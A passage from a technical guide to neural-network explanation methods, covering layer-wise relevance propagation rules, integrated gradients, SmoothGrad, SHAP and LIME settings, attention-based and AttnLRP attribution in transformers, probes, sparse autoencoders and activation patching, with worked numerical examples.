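| Epsilon, with ε = 0.5 | cⱼ / (z + ε · sign(z)) · R | 1.6, 0.8, −0.8 |
| Gamma, with γ = 1 | (cⱼ + γcⱼ⁺) / Σ(c + γc⁺) · R | 1.6, 0.8, −0.4 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 1, β = 0 | (α · cⱼ⁺ / Σc⁺ − β · cⱼ⁻ / Σc⁻) · R | 1.33, 0.67, 0 |
| Alpha-beta, with α = 2, β = 1 | same formula | 2.67, 1.33, −2 |

The scores add up to 2 under every rule except epsilon, where they add up to 1.6.

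The basic rule divides relevance among neurons in proportion to their contributions. Samek and colleagues show that applying it in every layer of a ReLU network without biases gives the same result as gradient times input. Used this way, the rule therefore has the same problem with noisy gradients.

The basic rule also produces huge scores when contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron has contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1, its inputs get 50 and −49. The epsilon rule dampens this by moving the denominator, z, away from zero. With ε = 0.4, the scores are 10 and −9.8, which add up to 0.2, so 0.8 of the relevance disappears. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues, 2019) describes this as absorbing relevance where the contributions are weak or contradictory. A larger ε leaves only the strongest parts of the explanation. The effect of ε also depends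 on the size of z. An ε of 0.01 hardly matters when z is 2, but it removes a third of the relevance when z is 0.02.

Biases absorb relevance too. If the neuron with contributions 2, 1 and −1 also has a bias of 2 and a relevance of 4, the basic rule assigns 2, 1 and −1 to its inputs and the remaining 2 to the bias. A heatmap's scores can therefore fail to add up to the output even when the code is correct.

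The gamma rule gives extra weight to positive contributions. With γ = 0 it is the basic rule, and as γ grows it approaches the alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0. That version ignores negative contributions, so for a positive output the heatmap can't show any evidence against the class.

Montavon and colleagues recommend α = 2 and β = 1 if the user needs negative scores or finds the heatmap too diffuse. They report that this setting worked well for the image network CaffeNet, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable for the deeper GoogleNet. The negative scores need careful reading because they always total −βR, however small the negative contributions are. If the third contribution in the example were −0.01 instead of −1, it would still get a score of −2. If there were no negative contribution, the other two inputs would get 2.67 and 1.33, which add up to 4 even though the relevance being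 distributed is only 2.

Papers also differ in the sign they give β, which can cause errors. Montavon and colleagues require α − β = 1. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) requires α + β = 1, so it lists the setting α = 2, β = 1 as α = 2, β = −1. Entering −1 into the formula in the table would make the third input's score +2 and the total 6. Working through one small neuron by hand is a quick way to find out which convention a program follows.

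### Rules for the first layer

Hidden ReLU neurons pass on values of zero or more, but the inputs to the first layer may be pixels with fixed limits or measurements of either sign. The special first-layer rules come from deep Taylor decomposition, which applies a Taylor expansion to each neuron separately. For a first-layer neuron without a bias, the method picks a reference input x̃ at which the neuron's weighted sum is zero. Input i then gets a share of the relevance in proportion to

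wᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

If x̃ is zero everywhere, this is the basic rule. For inputs that can take any real value, the method uses the nearest point where the sum is zero. Each input moves in proportion to its weight to reach that point, so the resulting rule, called the w² rule, assigns shares proportional to wᵢ².

For pixels with a lowest value l and a highest value h, the reference point has to stay within those limits. The method therefore moves pixels with positive weights towards l and pixels with negative weights towards h. The result is the box rule, in which the shares are proportional to

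wᵢ · (xᵢ − l) for positive weights

wᵢ · (xᵢ − h) for negative weights

Suppose a neuron with relevance 2 receives a white pixel (value 1) with a weight of 2 and a black pixel (value 0) with a weight of −1. The basic rule gives the white pixel a relevance of 2 and the black pixel 0. The box rule gives them 1.33 and 0.67, because the neuron's sum would have been 1 instead of 2 if the black pixel had been white. The w² rule gives them 1.6 and 0.4.

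The box rule needs the minimum and maximum pixel values after preprocessing. If a program subtracts 0.5 from each pixel and divides by 0.25, black becomes −2 and white becomes 2. A user who leaves the limits at 0 and 1 gets a heatmap based on the wrong reference values and no error message.

The w² rule ignores the input values when it divides a neuron's relevance. It shows which inputs feed the relevant neurons, but little about whether a high or low value mattered. The flat rule also ignores the weights, giving every connected input the same share. Anders and colleagues mention that this rule can be used to make heatmaps comparable between networks whose first-layer filters differ in size.

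### What has changed since the 2017 advice

In their 2017 guide, Montavon and colleagues mostly recommended choosing a network that suits LRP, and training one if necessary. They suggested a convolutional ReLU network with few fully connected layers, because LRP spreads relevance over too many neurons in those layers. They preferred sum or average pooling to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations. They also wanted biases to be zero or negative. Under that condition, deep Taylor decomposition justifies the rule with α = 1 and β = 0.

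This advice is useful to someone about to train a network, but an auditor can't follow it, because retraining a bank's or hospital's network with other layers would produce a different model. Still, a network's structure does seem to affect how well LRP works. When Samek and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels, LRP did better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50. They attribute this to VGG-16's standard pooling layers, though the two networks differ in other ways.

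In networks with max-pooling, the original LRP method gives all the relevance to the largest activation in each pool. Montavon and colleagues instead divide it in proportion to the activations. If a pool has activations of 3.0 and 2.9 and a relevance of 5.9, proportional division gives them 3.0 and 2.9, while the original method gives them 5.9 and 0, which a tiny change in the input can reverse.

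Two of the guide's tricks don't change the network. If a heatmap shows a grid or other noise from the first layer, the user can shift the image by a few pixels in various directions, compute a heatmap for each version, shift the heatmaps back and average them. This makes sense as long as the shifts barely change the target output. The other trick is for large images. A convolutional network can often process the whole image at once, which is faster than using overlapping windows, but padding at the borders can make the heatmap unreliable. The guide recommends overlapping windows for users who are unsure.

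The guide's default was a single rule for all hidden layers, with a special rule for the first layer. Researchers now usually combine several rules. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a comparison for geoscience, describes a combination that Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed as best practice in 2020. Anders and colleagues include another combination, EpsilonGammaBox, in their software.

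| Part of the network | Kohlbrenner's combination | EpsilonGammaBox |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | basic rule | epsilon rule |
| Convolutional layers | alpha-beta rule | gamma rule |
| First layer | alpha-beta rule, or flat rule in an extended version | box rule |

The usual argument for such combinations is that layers have different functions. Near the output, a few neurons represent many overlapping concepts, so a rule close to the network's calculation is suitable. In the middle, repeated filters create spurious variation that the epsilon rule can remove. Near the input, the gamma rule spreads relevance over a whole feature, such as an eye, instead of single pixels. In an appendix, Anders and colleagues place the gamma rule close to the output, but their reason concerns the lower layers, where Samek and colleagues recommend it.

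Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *EVO-LRP* that nobody has rigorously validated these intuitions. The combinations are reasonable starting points, but users still need to test them on their own network.

Other kinds of data and layers need different rules. Arras and colleagues report that the epsilon rule with a small ε works well for convolutional networks that process text. For LSTMs, recurrent networks in which one neuron, the gate, multiplies the signal from another to control how much of it passes through, their rule gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, because the gate is meant to control the flow of information, not carry it. A gate that lets through the word "terrible" therefore receives no relevance, even if closing it would have reversed the prediction. The attention layers of transformers also need their own rules.

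### Merging batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the values from neighbouring layers to make training more stable. In a trained network, the mean μ and variance v are fixed, so the layer performs the same multiplication and addition every time:

BN(s) = g · (s − μ) / √(v + e) + t

Here g and t are learned numbers and e is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If a linear layer computes s = w·x + b just before, a single linear layer can replace both:

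new w = g / √(v + e) · w

new b = g / √(v + e) · (b − μ) + t

Merging batch normalisation into the linear layer before it leaves the output the same but can completely change LRP's result. Suppose a linear layer computes s = x₁ − 2x₂ and batch normalisation multiplies this by −1. The final value is −x₁ + 2x₂. When both inputs are 1, this equals 1, with x₂ raising it and x₁ lowering it. If LRP skips the batch normalisation layer, as the original LRP paper proposed, it distributes the relevance according to the contributions to s, which are 1 and −2. With α = 1 and β = 0, all the relevance goes to x₁, the wrong input. After merging, the contributions are −1 and 2, so all the relevance goes to x₂.

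Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues worked out how to merge these layers in several common architectures (*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, 2022). VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet apply batch normalisation directly after a linear or convolutional layer, so the formulas above are enough. If batch normalisation comes just before a convolutional layer with padding, the merged bias has to vary across the image, which a standard convolutional layer doesn't allow.

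In DenseNet, a ReLU sits between the batch normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues move the batch normalisation after the activation so that it can merge with the convolution. For positive g, they replace the ReLU with a function that raises any value below z* to z*, where z* is the value that batch normalisation turns into 0.

They compared explanations before and after merging on photographs and on a task in which a network answers questions about artificial scenes. Merging generally improved the explanations, but the effect depended on which aspect they measured. Merging leaves the predictions unchanged and corrects errors like the one in the example, so there is a good case for doing it before using LRP even where the measured benefit is small. Methods that depend only on the network's overall function, such as integrated gradients, don't need it.

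### LRP in current software

Zennit, the LRP program by Anders and colleagues, works with networks written in PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library. PyTorch already passes gradients backwards through a network. Zennit attaches a small function to each selected layer, and this function replaces the gradient with relevance. Computing an LRP heatmap is therefore much like computing a gradient. Two other programs, published with Zennit, help users analyse large collections of heatmaps.

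A typical calculation for VGG-16 has four steps:

1. Switch the network to evaluation mode, so that batch normalisation uses its fixed values, and record the target output.
2. Select the procedure that temporarily merges batch normalisation into the neighbouring layers, and check that the target output stays the same.
3. Select a combination of rules, such as EpsilonGammaBox, and enter the lowest and highest possible input values for the box rule.
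4. Pass the target output back to the input and compare the sum of the scores with it. Look for an explanation if biases and ε can't account for the difference.

ResNets need one more change. They add a layer's input to its output, and developers often write this addition in the code instead of defining it as a layer. Zennit can't assign a rule to an addition written this way, so it temporarily replaces the addition with a layer that does the same calculation.

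Anders and colleagues write that Captum, another PyTorch program, offers only the epsilon rule for LRP and can't assign different rules to different layers. They have an interest in the comparison, and software changes quickly, so users should check the current documentation. To reproduce an LRP heatmap, a reader needs to know which rules the user applied, their parameters and whether the user merged any layers.

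### Integration steps

A program can't calculate the integral in integrated gradients exactly, so it divides the path into steps and averages the gradients. Consider again the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 3, the correct attribution is 1. If the program takes the gradient at the middle of each step, it gets these results:

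| Steps | Attribution | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 50% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 50 | 1.02 | 2% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1% |

For a real network, the user doesn't know the correct attributions but does know their correct total. Completeness provides a check:

gap = |Σ Rᵢ − (f(x) − f(x′))| / |f(x) − f(x′)|

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′). If the gap is larger, the user should increase the number of steps. When f(x) and f(x′) are almost equal, the absolute difference is more informative than the percentage, because calculating the percentage means dividing by a number close to zero.

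A small gap doesn't prove that the individual scores are accurate, because errors can cancel. For example, if two inputs both equal 3 and the output is f(x₁) − f(x₂), the program with two steps gives them scores of 1.5 and −1.5 instead of 1 and −1. The scores add up to 0, the correct total, although each is off by 50%. A second check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change. The number of steps should suit the most difficult inputs in the data set, so it is worth checking more than one input.

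The check also can't detect a poor choice of baseline. Samek and colleagues show that for a ReLU network without biases and a baseline of zero, the gradient is the same all along the path. A single step then gives a gap of zero, but the result is just gradient times input, which is noisy. In their own comparison, they therefore averaged over five random starting points near zero, with five steps from each, for a total of 25 evaluations per image. With VGG-16, they could explain 5.8 images per second this way, compared with 204 for LRP.

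### Noise levels and patch sizes

In SmoothGrad, the number of noisy copies affects only the accuracy of the averaged gradient, but the noise level determines how large a neighbourhood the average covers. At x = 2, the same function f is flat and its gradient is 0. The averaged gradient equals the probability that the noise moves x below 1, where the slope is 1:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Averaged gradient at x = 2 |
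|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.31 |

All four values are correct. With little noise, the average describes the effect of tiny changes to this input, while with a lot of noise it also includes changes that may produce unrealistic inputs. Smilkov and colleagues introduced SmoothGrad in 2017 and suggested a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of input values, based largely on how the heatmaps looked. That range is a starting point, and it is better to compute heatmaps at several noise levels and report which features stay near the top. The user should also run the model on the noisy copies. If the model no longer assigns most of them to the class it predicted for the original input, the average describes a different region of inputs from the one in question.

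In LIME, the width of the weighting function π(z) plays a similar role. Widening it gives altered inputs far from the original more influence on the linear model.

Occlusion needs a patch size and a stride, the distance between neighbouring patch positions. Samek and colleagues used patches of 32 by 32 pixels and a stride of 16, which gives 169 positions on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Halving the stride raises this to 625 and gives a finer map of the same effect. A smaller patch changes the measured effect, because it may cover only one of several redundant features, such as one eye of a dog.

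### Sample counts in SHAP and LIME

The scores in a Shapley estimate can add up to the correct total even when there are too few samples, so checking their sum doesn't help in choosing the sample size. A common estimation method adds the features in random orders and records how much each one changes the output. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with 0 representing an absent feature, the feature added last gets 1 and the other gets 0. After one order, the scores are (1, 0) or (0, 1), which have the correct sum, but the true values are ½ each. Kernel SHAP also forces its scores to add up to the correct total, however few samples it uses.

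Repeating the calculation ten times with fresh random samples is more informative, because the user can then compute the standard deviation of each feature's score. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.5/√n for n random orders, so halving it takes four times as many orders. It is 0.05 after 100 orders and 0.005 after 10,000.

The number of samples needed depends on the claim. Suppose two features have scores of 0.30 and 0.26, and each score varies by 0.05 between runs. Their order is then unreliable, though both clearly rank above a feature with a score of 0.02. The user can report the two as tied or take more samples. Sixteen times as many samples would reduce the variation to about 0.0125, which would make the difference of 0.04 fairly convincing.

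If SHAP uses a random sample of real cases as its baseline, each repeat run should draw a new sample. Otherwise the runs can agree closely while all depending on the same unusual group of, say, 50 patients.

If repeated runs of LIME give similar explanations, it has enough altered inputs to fit its linear model reliably, but that model may still approximate the network poorly. The user should therefore also measure how well the linear model predicts the network's outputs for new altered inputs, weighting each input by its closeness to the original. If the fit is poor, more samples won't help, and the user needs a smaller neighbourhood, different features or another method.

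### What to tune on

With so many settings available, users may be tempted to adjust them until the heatmap looks right. Samek and colleagues do something close to this in a worked example with a network that estimates people's ages from photographs. Using the epsilon rule in all layers gave a complicated heatmap with frequent sign changes. They then tried a combination of rules, found its heatmap much easier to interpret, and recommended trying different parameters.

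Trying several settings is sensible, but a clearer picture is evidence only that the explanation is plausible. Suppose a network for chest X-rays relies on a small hospital label in the corner. With one setting, the explanation highlights the label, and with another it highlights mostly the lungs. A doctor who expects to see the lungs will choose the second setting and miss the network's reliance on the label, which the explanation was supposed to reveal.

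Montavon and colleagues suggest choosing rules by a measured criterion, such as how quickly the output falls when the highest-ranked pixels are removed. Pahde and colleagues also measure how concentrated the heatmap is, how stable it is under small changes to the input, how much of it falls on the object, and how much it changes when the target class changes. They note that these criteria partly conflict.

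Some of these criteria are also easy to satisfy with a useless explanation. A method that always credits the top left pixel is perfectly concentrated and perfectly stable. Concentration and stability are therefore better used to choose among settings that are about equally faithful. Scoring heatmaps by their overlap with the object would favour the doctor's choice in the X-ray example. Overlap is a suitable target only where the user has good reason to believe that the network's evidence lies inside the marked area.

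Zhang and colleagues automate the search. Their program repeatedly varies the LRP parameters of each layer in VGG-16, keeps the more successful combinations and uses them to generate new ones. They tuned the parameters on 64 images and report better scores than those of standard methods. But the results are hard to trust. They define faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which can't exceed 1, but report 1.46 for their best version and 2.24 for LIME. Reversing every sign in a heatmap would also leave its score unchanged, because they take the absolute value. The comparison favours their method too, because they tuned it for the same measures they used to compare it with the others.

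A more reliable approach is to choose the criterion and a short list of settings before looking at any heatmaps, then tune on one set of inputs and test on another. The test should also use a different method of replacing deleted features, since reusing the one from tuning could inflate the result. If two settings perform about equally well but produce different heatmaps, the user should show both heatmaps.

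## Explaining transformers and language models

A text transformer takes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model generates its answer one token at a time, choosing each from tens of thousands of candidates. An answer of 200 tokens therefore has 200 sets of logits, and the user has to decide which number to explain. Transformers also compute attention weights, which look like ready-made attributions.

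An attention layer gives each token a new vector, which is a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from the tokens in the text. The weights add up to 1 and depend on how well the token's "query" vector matches the "key" vectors of the tokens it draws on.

### Are attention weights explanations?

People who use attention as an explanation assume that the words with the largest weights were responsible for the prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks with a single attention layer near the output. They first compared attention with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which are occlusion scores for single words. The average rank correlation between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for messages about hockey or baseball. In simpler networks that process each word separately before attention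 combines them, the correlation was about 0.65 on both tasks.

Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. One network gave a review a 0.01 probability of being positive, apparently because of the word "waste". They found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and gave the same 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is misleading.

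Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace chose attention weights separately for each text, overriding the trained part of the network that computes them. The average review had 179 tokens, so many different weightings can easily produce the same single-number output. Wiegreffe and Pinter also regard attention as one possible explanation of a prediction, which the existence of other explanations doesn't refute.

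The first experiment in "Attention is not not Explanation" set all attention weights equal and retrained the network. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the learned attention weights could explain little about the predictions. On hospital notes about diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

"Attention is not not Explanation" also describes networks trained to make nearly the same predictions as the originals with different attention weights. It compares the two sets of weights by using each in a simple network that processes every word in isolation. On film reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative ones. But on notes about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals.

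Attention weights therefore often carry information about which words matter for a task. But a second network's success with them doesn't show that the first network's prediction depended on those words, as faithfulness requires. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves found the comparison with gradients convincing. Alternative weights may be easy to find only in classification, since *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training procedure failed to produce them for question answering and inference.

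The token that gets the most attention in a transformer isn't always the one that contributes most to the output. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their value vectors would add 0.1 and 5 to the target output. Their contributions are 0.09 and 0.5, so the token with less attention contributes more. Attention weights are also the same whichever output the user wants to explain, so they can't show why a model preferred one answer to another. Attention rollout, a common method that multiplies the weights of successive layers, doesn't solve either problem.

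### LRP for attention layers

LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Suppose an attention weight of 0.5 is multiplied by a value of 4, and the product has a relevance of 2. Conservative propagation (Ali and colleagues, 2022) treats the weight as a constant and gives all the relevance to the value. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives 1 to the weight and 1 to the value, then passes the weight's share back to the query and key vectors that produced the weight.

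The choice resembles the one for gates in LSTMs. In the question "When did she win her second prize?", the word "second" may matter mainly because it directs attention to the right date in a text. AttnLRP can give the word relevance for this role, while conservative propagation gives it none.

To reach the queries and keys, AttnLRP has to pass relevance through the softmax, the function that turns matching scores into weights that sum to 1. If the softmax has inputs xᵢ and outputs sᵢ with relevance Rᵢ, the rule is

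new Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

For inputs of 2 and 0, a softmax outputs 0.88 and 0.12. If the first output has a relevance of 1 and the second has 0, AttnLRP assigns 2 · (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 to the first input and 0 to the second, so 0.76 is lost. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by arguing that a softmax returns equal weights even when all its inputs are zero, much as a neuron with a bias does not need any input to return a value. But because of the loss, AttnLRP scores need not add up to the target output.

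Normalisation layers also need special treatment. They divide a token's vector by a measure of its size, so making the vector 10% longer hardly changes the result. A linear approximation at that point would therefore lose almost all the relevance. To avoid this, Ali and colleagues treat the divisor as a constant, as does AttnLRP.

### Reported faithfulness and cost

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP by deleting tokens or image patches in order of relevance. Their score is the area between two curves of the model's output, one for deleting the least relevant parts first and one for deleting the most relevant first.

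| Method | Vision transformer, photographs | LLaMA 2, film reviews | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Conservative propagation | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

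*Higher is better.*

On LLaMA 2, plain attention rollout did worse than random scores. AttnLRP did best on all three tasks, but its large lead on photographs comes mostly from using the gamma rule in the linear layers, where conservative propagation used the epsilon rule, and not from how it handles attention. Conservative propagation scored 6.06 when it also used the gamma rule. Achtibat and colleagues found little visible noise in language models and recommend the epsilon rule for them.

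AttnLRP's other advantage is speed. With a standard memory-saving technique, it needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however long the text is. Leave-one-out needs one forward pass per token, so a 12,000-token prompt takes 12,000 passes. Methods that use second derivatives are also slow. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Processing the text in overlapping windows cut the time to 690 seconds but lowered the faithfulness score from 0.58 to 0.54.

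If a company offers its model only through an online service, outsiders can't use LRP or gradients. They can only change the prompt and compare outputs.

### Objections and later versions

Like earlier forms of LRP, AttnLRP can give different explanations for two programs that calculate the same thing. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with 2 · 3 · 4 = 24. If a program first multiplies 2 by 3, the 4 gets half the relevance, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it first multiplies 3 by 4, they are 12, 6 and 6. Setting any of the three factors to zero lowers the output by 24 in both programs.

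You and colleagues also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores on BERT, a language model from 2018. On short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for conservative propagation and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the averages were 0.26 and 0.25. They concluded that passing relevance through the softmax is a major source of error.

That conclusion depends on using leave-one-out as the standard, but leave-one-out misses redundant words. In the same study's deletion test, AttnLRP scored 0.83 on the short reviews, conservative propagation 0.79 and leave-one-out 0.78. On the longer reviews, AttnLRP scored 6.36, conservative propagation 6.75 and leave-one-out 3.14. Neither version of LRP is clearly better, so it makes sense to test both on the model at hand.

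Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP ignore position. A transformer needs information about word order, and some models supply it by adding a position vector to each token's vector. If the token contributes 0.6 to a sum and its position 0.4, 40% of the relevance belongs to the position. Their method, PA-LRP, calculates this share, including for models such as LLaMA 3 that encode position inside the attention layers. They report better results than AttnLRP with a similar amount of computation. But they add up only the positive scores at the end, so their heatmaps can't show evidence against an output.

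Newer software is designed to make LRP easier to apply. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) attaches rules to basic mathematical operations instead of whole layers, and its program handled 31,464 of 31,465 operations in 15 models without model-specific code. This figure measures compatibility and doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful. LXT, the library for AttnLRP, includes an efficient version and a slower one that follows the mathematics explicitly. Comparing the two on a short input is a useful check.

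For transformers trained on gene activity in individual cells, *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) reports faithfulness scores of 1.28, 0.95 and 5.14 for LRP, compared with 0.02, 0.00 and 0.89 for attention rollout.

### From tokens to words and passages

LRP and gradient × input give a score to every number in a token's vector, and the user adds these up to get one score per token. The user can then add token scores to get a score for a word, sentence or passage. If a model splits "unbelievable" into "un", "believ" and "able" with scores of 3, −1 and 1, the word gets 3. Longer passages tend to get larger totals, as large image regions do.

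Some tokens are markers for the start of a text or a change of speaker rather than words. The first token often receives a lot of attention whatever the text is about. If this marker scores 8 and no word scores above 1, a heatmap scaled to the maximum will look almost blank. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves such markers out when scaling its heatmaps. Leaving them out can hide a large part of the calculation, so it is best to report their total score separately.

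### Choosing a target in generated text

For a single generated token, as for a class, the best target to explain is often a difference between two logits, such as the logit of the token produced minus that of an alternative. Tan and colleagues used this target to study errors of language models with up to 8 billion parameters. In one case, the prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas. After the words "In the land of thy golden halls", the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it got a negative score in a larger model and not in the smallest one.

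Each pair of tokens consisted of the first token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative that put the answer back on a correct course. Four language models proposed the wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The logit difference also had to exceed 1, so the model that produced the answer had to give the wrong token more than 2.7 times the probability of the alternative. Only 17% to 21% of the failures in instruction following, programming and agent tasks met all these conditions, compared with 41% in mathematics.

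Input heatmaps revealed a pattern in most of the usable cases, except in mathematics. When a model calculated 1.0175²⁰ as 1.40 instead of 1.41, the heatmap couldn't show where the arithmetic failed. Whether a heatmap explained an error was judged by eye, which leaves room for plausible but wrong interpretations. Masking an average of about two of the highest-ranked tokens reversed the model's preference, which is stronger evidence that those tokens mattered.

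Tan and colleagues also found that scores became more negative in larger models and later in training, and they interpret this as evidence of genuine improvement. But LRP divides up the logit difference, at least approximately, and that difference is negative when a model gives the correct token the higher logit. The model's scores will therefore tend to be more negative regardless of how it computes that output.

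To explain a whole answer, the user can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

log p(answer) = Σₜ log p(tokenₜ | prompt and earlier tokens)

This total can be misleading. If the answer is "Marie Curie", the token "Curie" may depend mostly on "Marie", which the model has just written, and hardly on the prompt. A user who wants to know why the model named this person should explain the choice of "Marie", ideally in contrast to another candidate. When errors build up over many steps of reasoning, no single token is decisive, and Tan and colleagues leave these errors to future work.

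### Attributing an answer to retrieved documents

Many systems search for documents and insert them into the prompt before the model answers. Users then want to know which document the answer came from. A citation isn't proof, because the model generates citations the same way as the rest of the text. A document may also contain the right answer without having influenced the model's output, if the model had already learned the fact in training.

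One option is to add up each document's token scores. In a test by Achtibat and colleagues with Mixtral 8x7b, the token with the highest AttnLRP score was inside the marked answer passage 96% of the time, compared with 50% for conservative propagation and 5% for attention rollout. They acknowledge that the model may also have used words outside the marked passage.

With only a few documents, the user can instead remove them and recalculate the log-probability of the same answer. Suppose documents A and B both give the year in which a company was founded. The log-probability of the answer is −0.1 with both documents, −0.2 with either one and −4 with neither. Removing one document changes it by only 0.1, so leave-one-out makes both look unimportant, but each has a Shapley value of 1.95. Computing exact Shapley values for five documents takes only 32 runs.

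Another test is to change the fact itself. If the year in the documents is 1912, the user can change it to 1915 wherever it appears and generate the answer again. If the answer is still 1912, the model probably relied on what it learned in training. If the answer changes to 1915, the model can take the year from the documents.

### Probes and control tasks

Input attributions don't show what the network represents in its intermediate layers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun, from the activations in one layer. If it predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, though the network may not use that information.

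A probe can also learn the task by itself. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019. They gave each word in the vocabulary an arbitrary label, so that "dog" might always be 1 and "river" always 0, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. The network can't have represented them, so the probe has to memorise them. The measure of interest is

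selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe reaches 95% on nouns and 90% on the arbitrary labels, while a small one reaches 92% and 60%. The small probe is less accurate on nouns, but it is better evidence about the network because its selectivity is 32 points, compared with 5 for the large probe.

Randomly initialised networks provide another control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a probe that used activations from a version of BERT with random weights to predict whether film reviews were positive, with better than chance accuracy. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on the words in the text, so the probe could learn that "awful" indicates a negative review. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy on the trained network with its accuracy on a random one, as well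 as with chance.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe looks for a property that the user has chosen. A sparse autoencoder tries to find features without being told what to look for. It converts a vector of activations x into a much longer list of features z, of which only a few are active at a time, and then reconstructs x from them. In the version that *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) applies to a transformer trained on recordings from the brain, the formulas are

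z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec z + b

TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖². A vector of 1,000 activations might become 16,000 features, of which 32 are active. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and label the feature, for example "cold places".

There are too many features to label by hand, so a language model often writes the descriptions. An automated test then checks how well each description predicts when the feature is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from networks with random weights can do about as well on such tests. Even a random network passes on information about which word it received, so it can have a feature that is active on the word "dog",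 which is easy to describe.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title emphasizes the metrics, which is a fairer reading. A good score on these metrics can't show that a feature reflects something the network learned, but autoencoders may still find such features in trained networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used autoencoder features to classify texts in more than 100 data sets, including some with few examples or noisy labels. The features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary classifiers trained directly on the activations. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learned different sets of features. For one large autoencoder trained on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds.

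Peng and colleagues replied in 2025 that these comparisons test autoencoders on the wrong use. If researchers already know which concept they want to detect, they can train a probe for it. Autoencoders are more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a feature is a hypothesis that needs further evidence. The user should at least check whether the feature reappears with another seed and whether a similar one appears in a random network.

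### Changing a feature inside the network

The most direct evidence comes from changing an internal feature and observing the output. Achtibat and colleagues gave the model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it completed with "Arctic". Using AttnLRP, they identified a neuron in layer 17 that was active on texts about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another that was active on texts about sweets, the model instead placed the ice bear in a candy store.

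This shows that the two neurons together can change the answer, but not how much the cold neuron contributed to "Arctic", because the researchers changed both at once and pushed one far above its normal level. Switching off only the cold neuron would test that better.

Activation patching keeps the changes within a more normal range by copying activations from one run of the model to another. Suppose the target is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". It is 4 for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −4 for "The Colosseum is in". The user runs the second prompt but replaces the activations in one layer with those from the first, and the target rises to 2. The share restored is

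(patched − second prompt) / (first prompt − second prompt) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%

The patched layer therefore carries much of the information that separates the two answers. Tan and colleagues note that it is often hard to construct a suitable pair of prompts for real failures.

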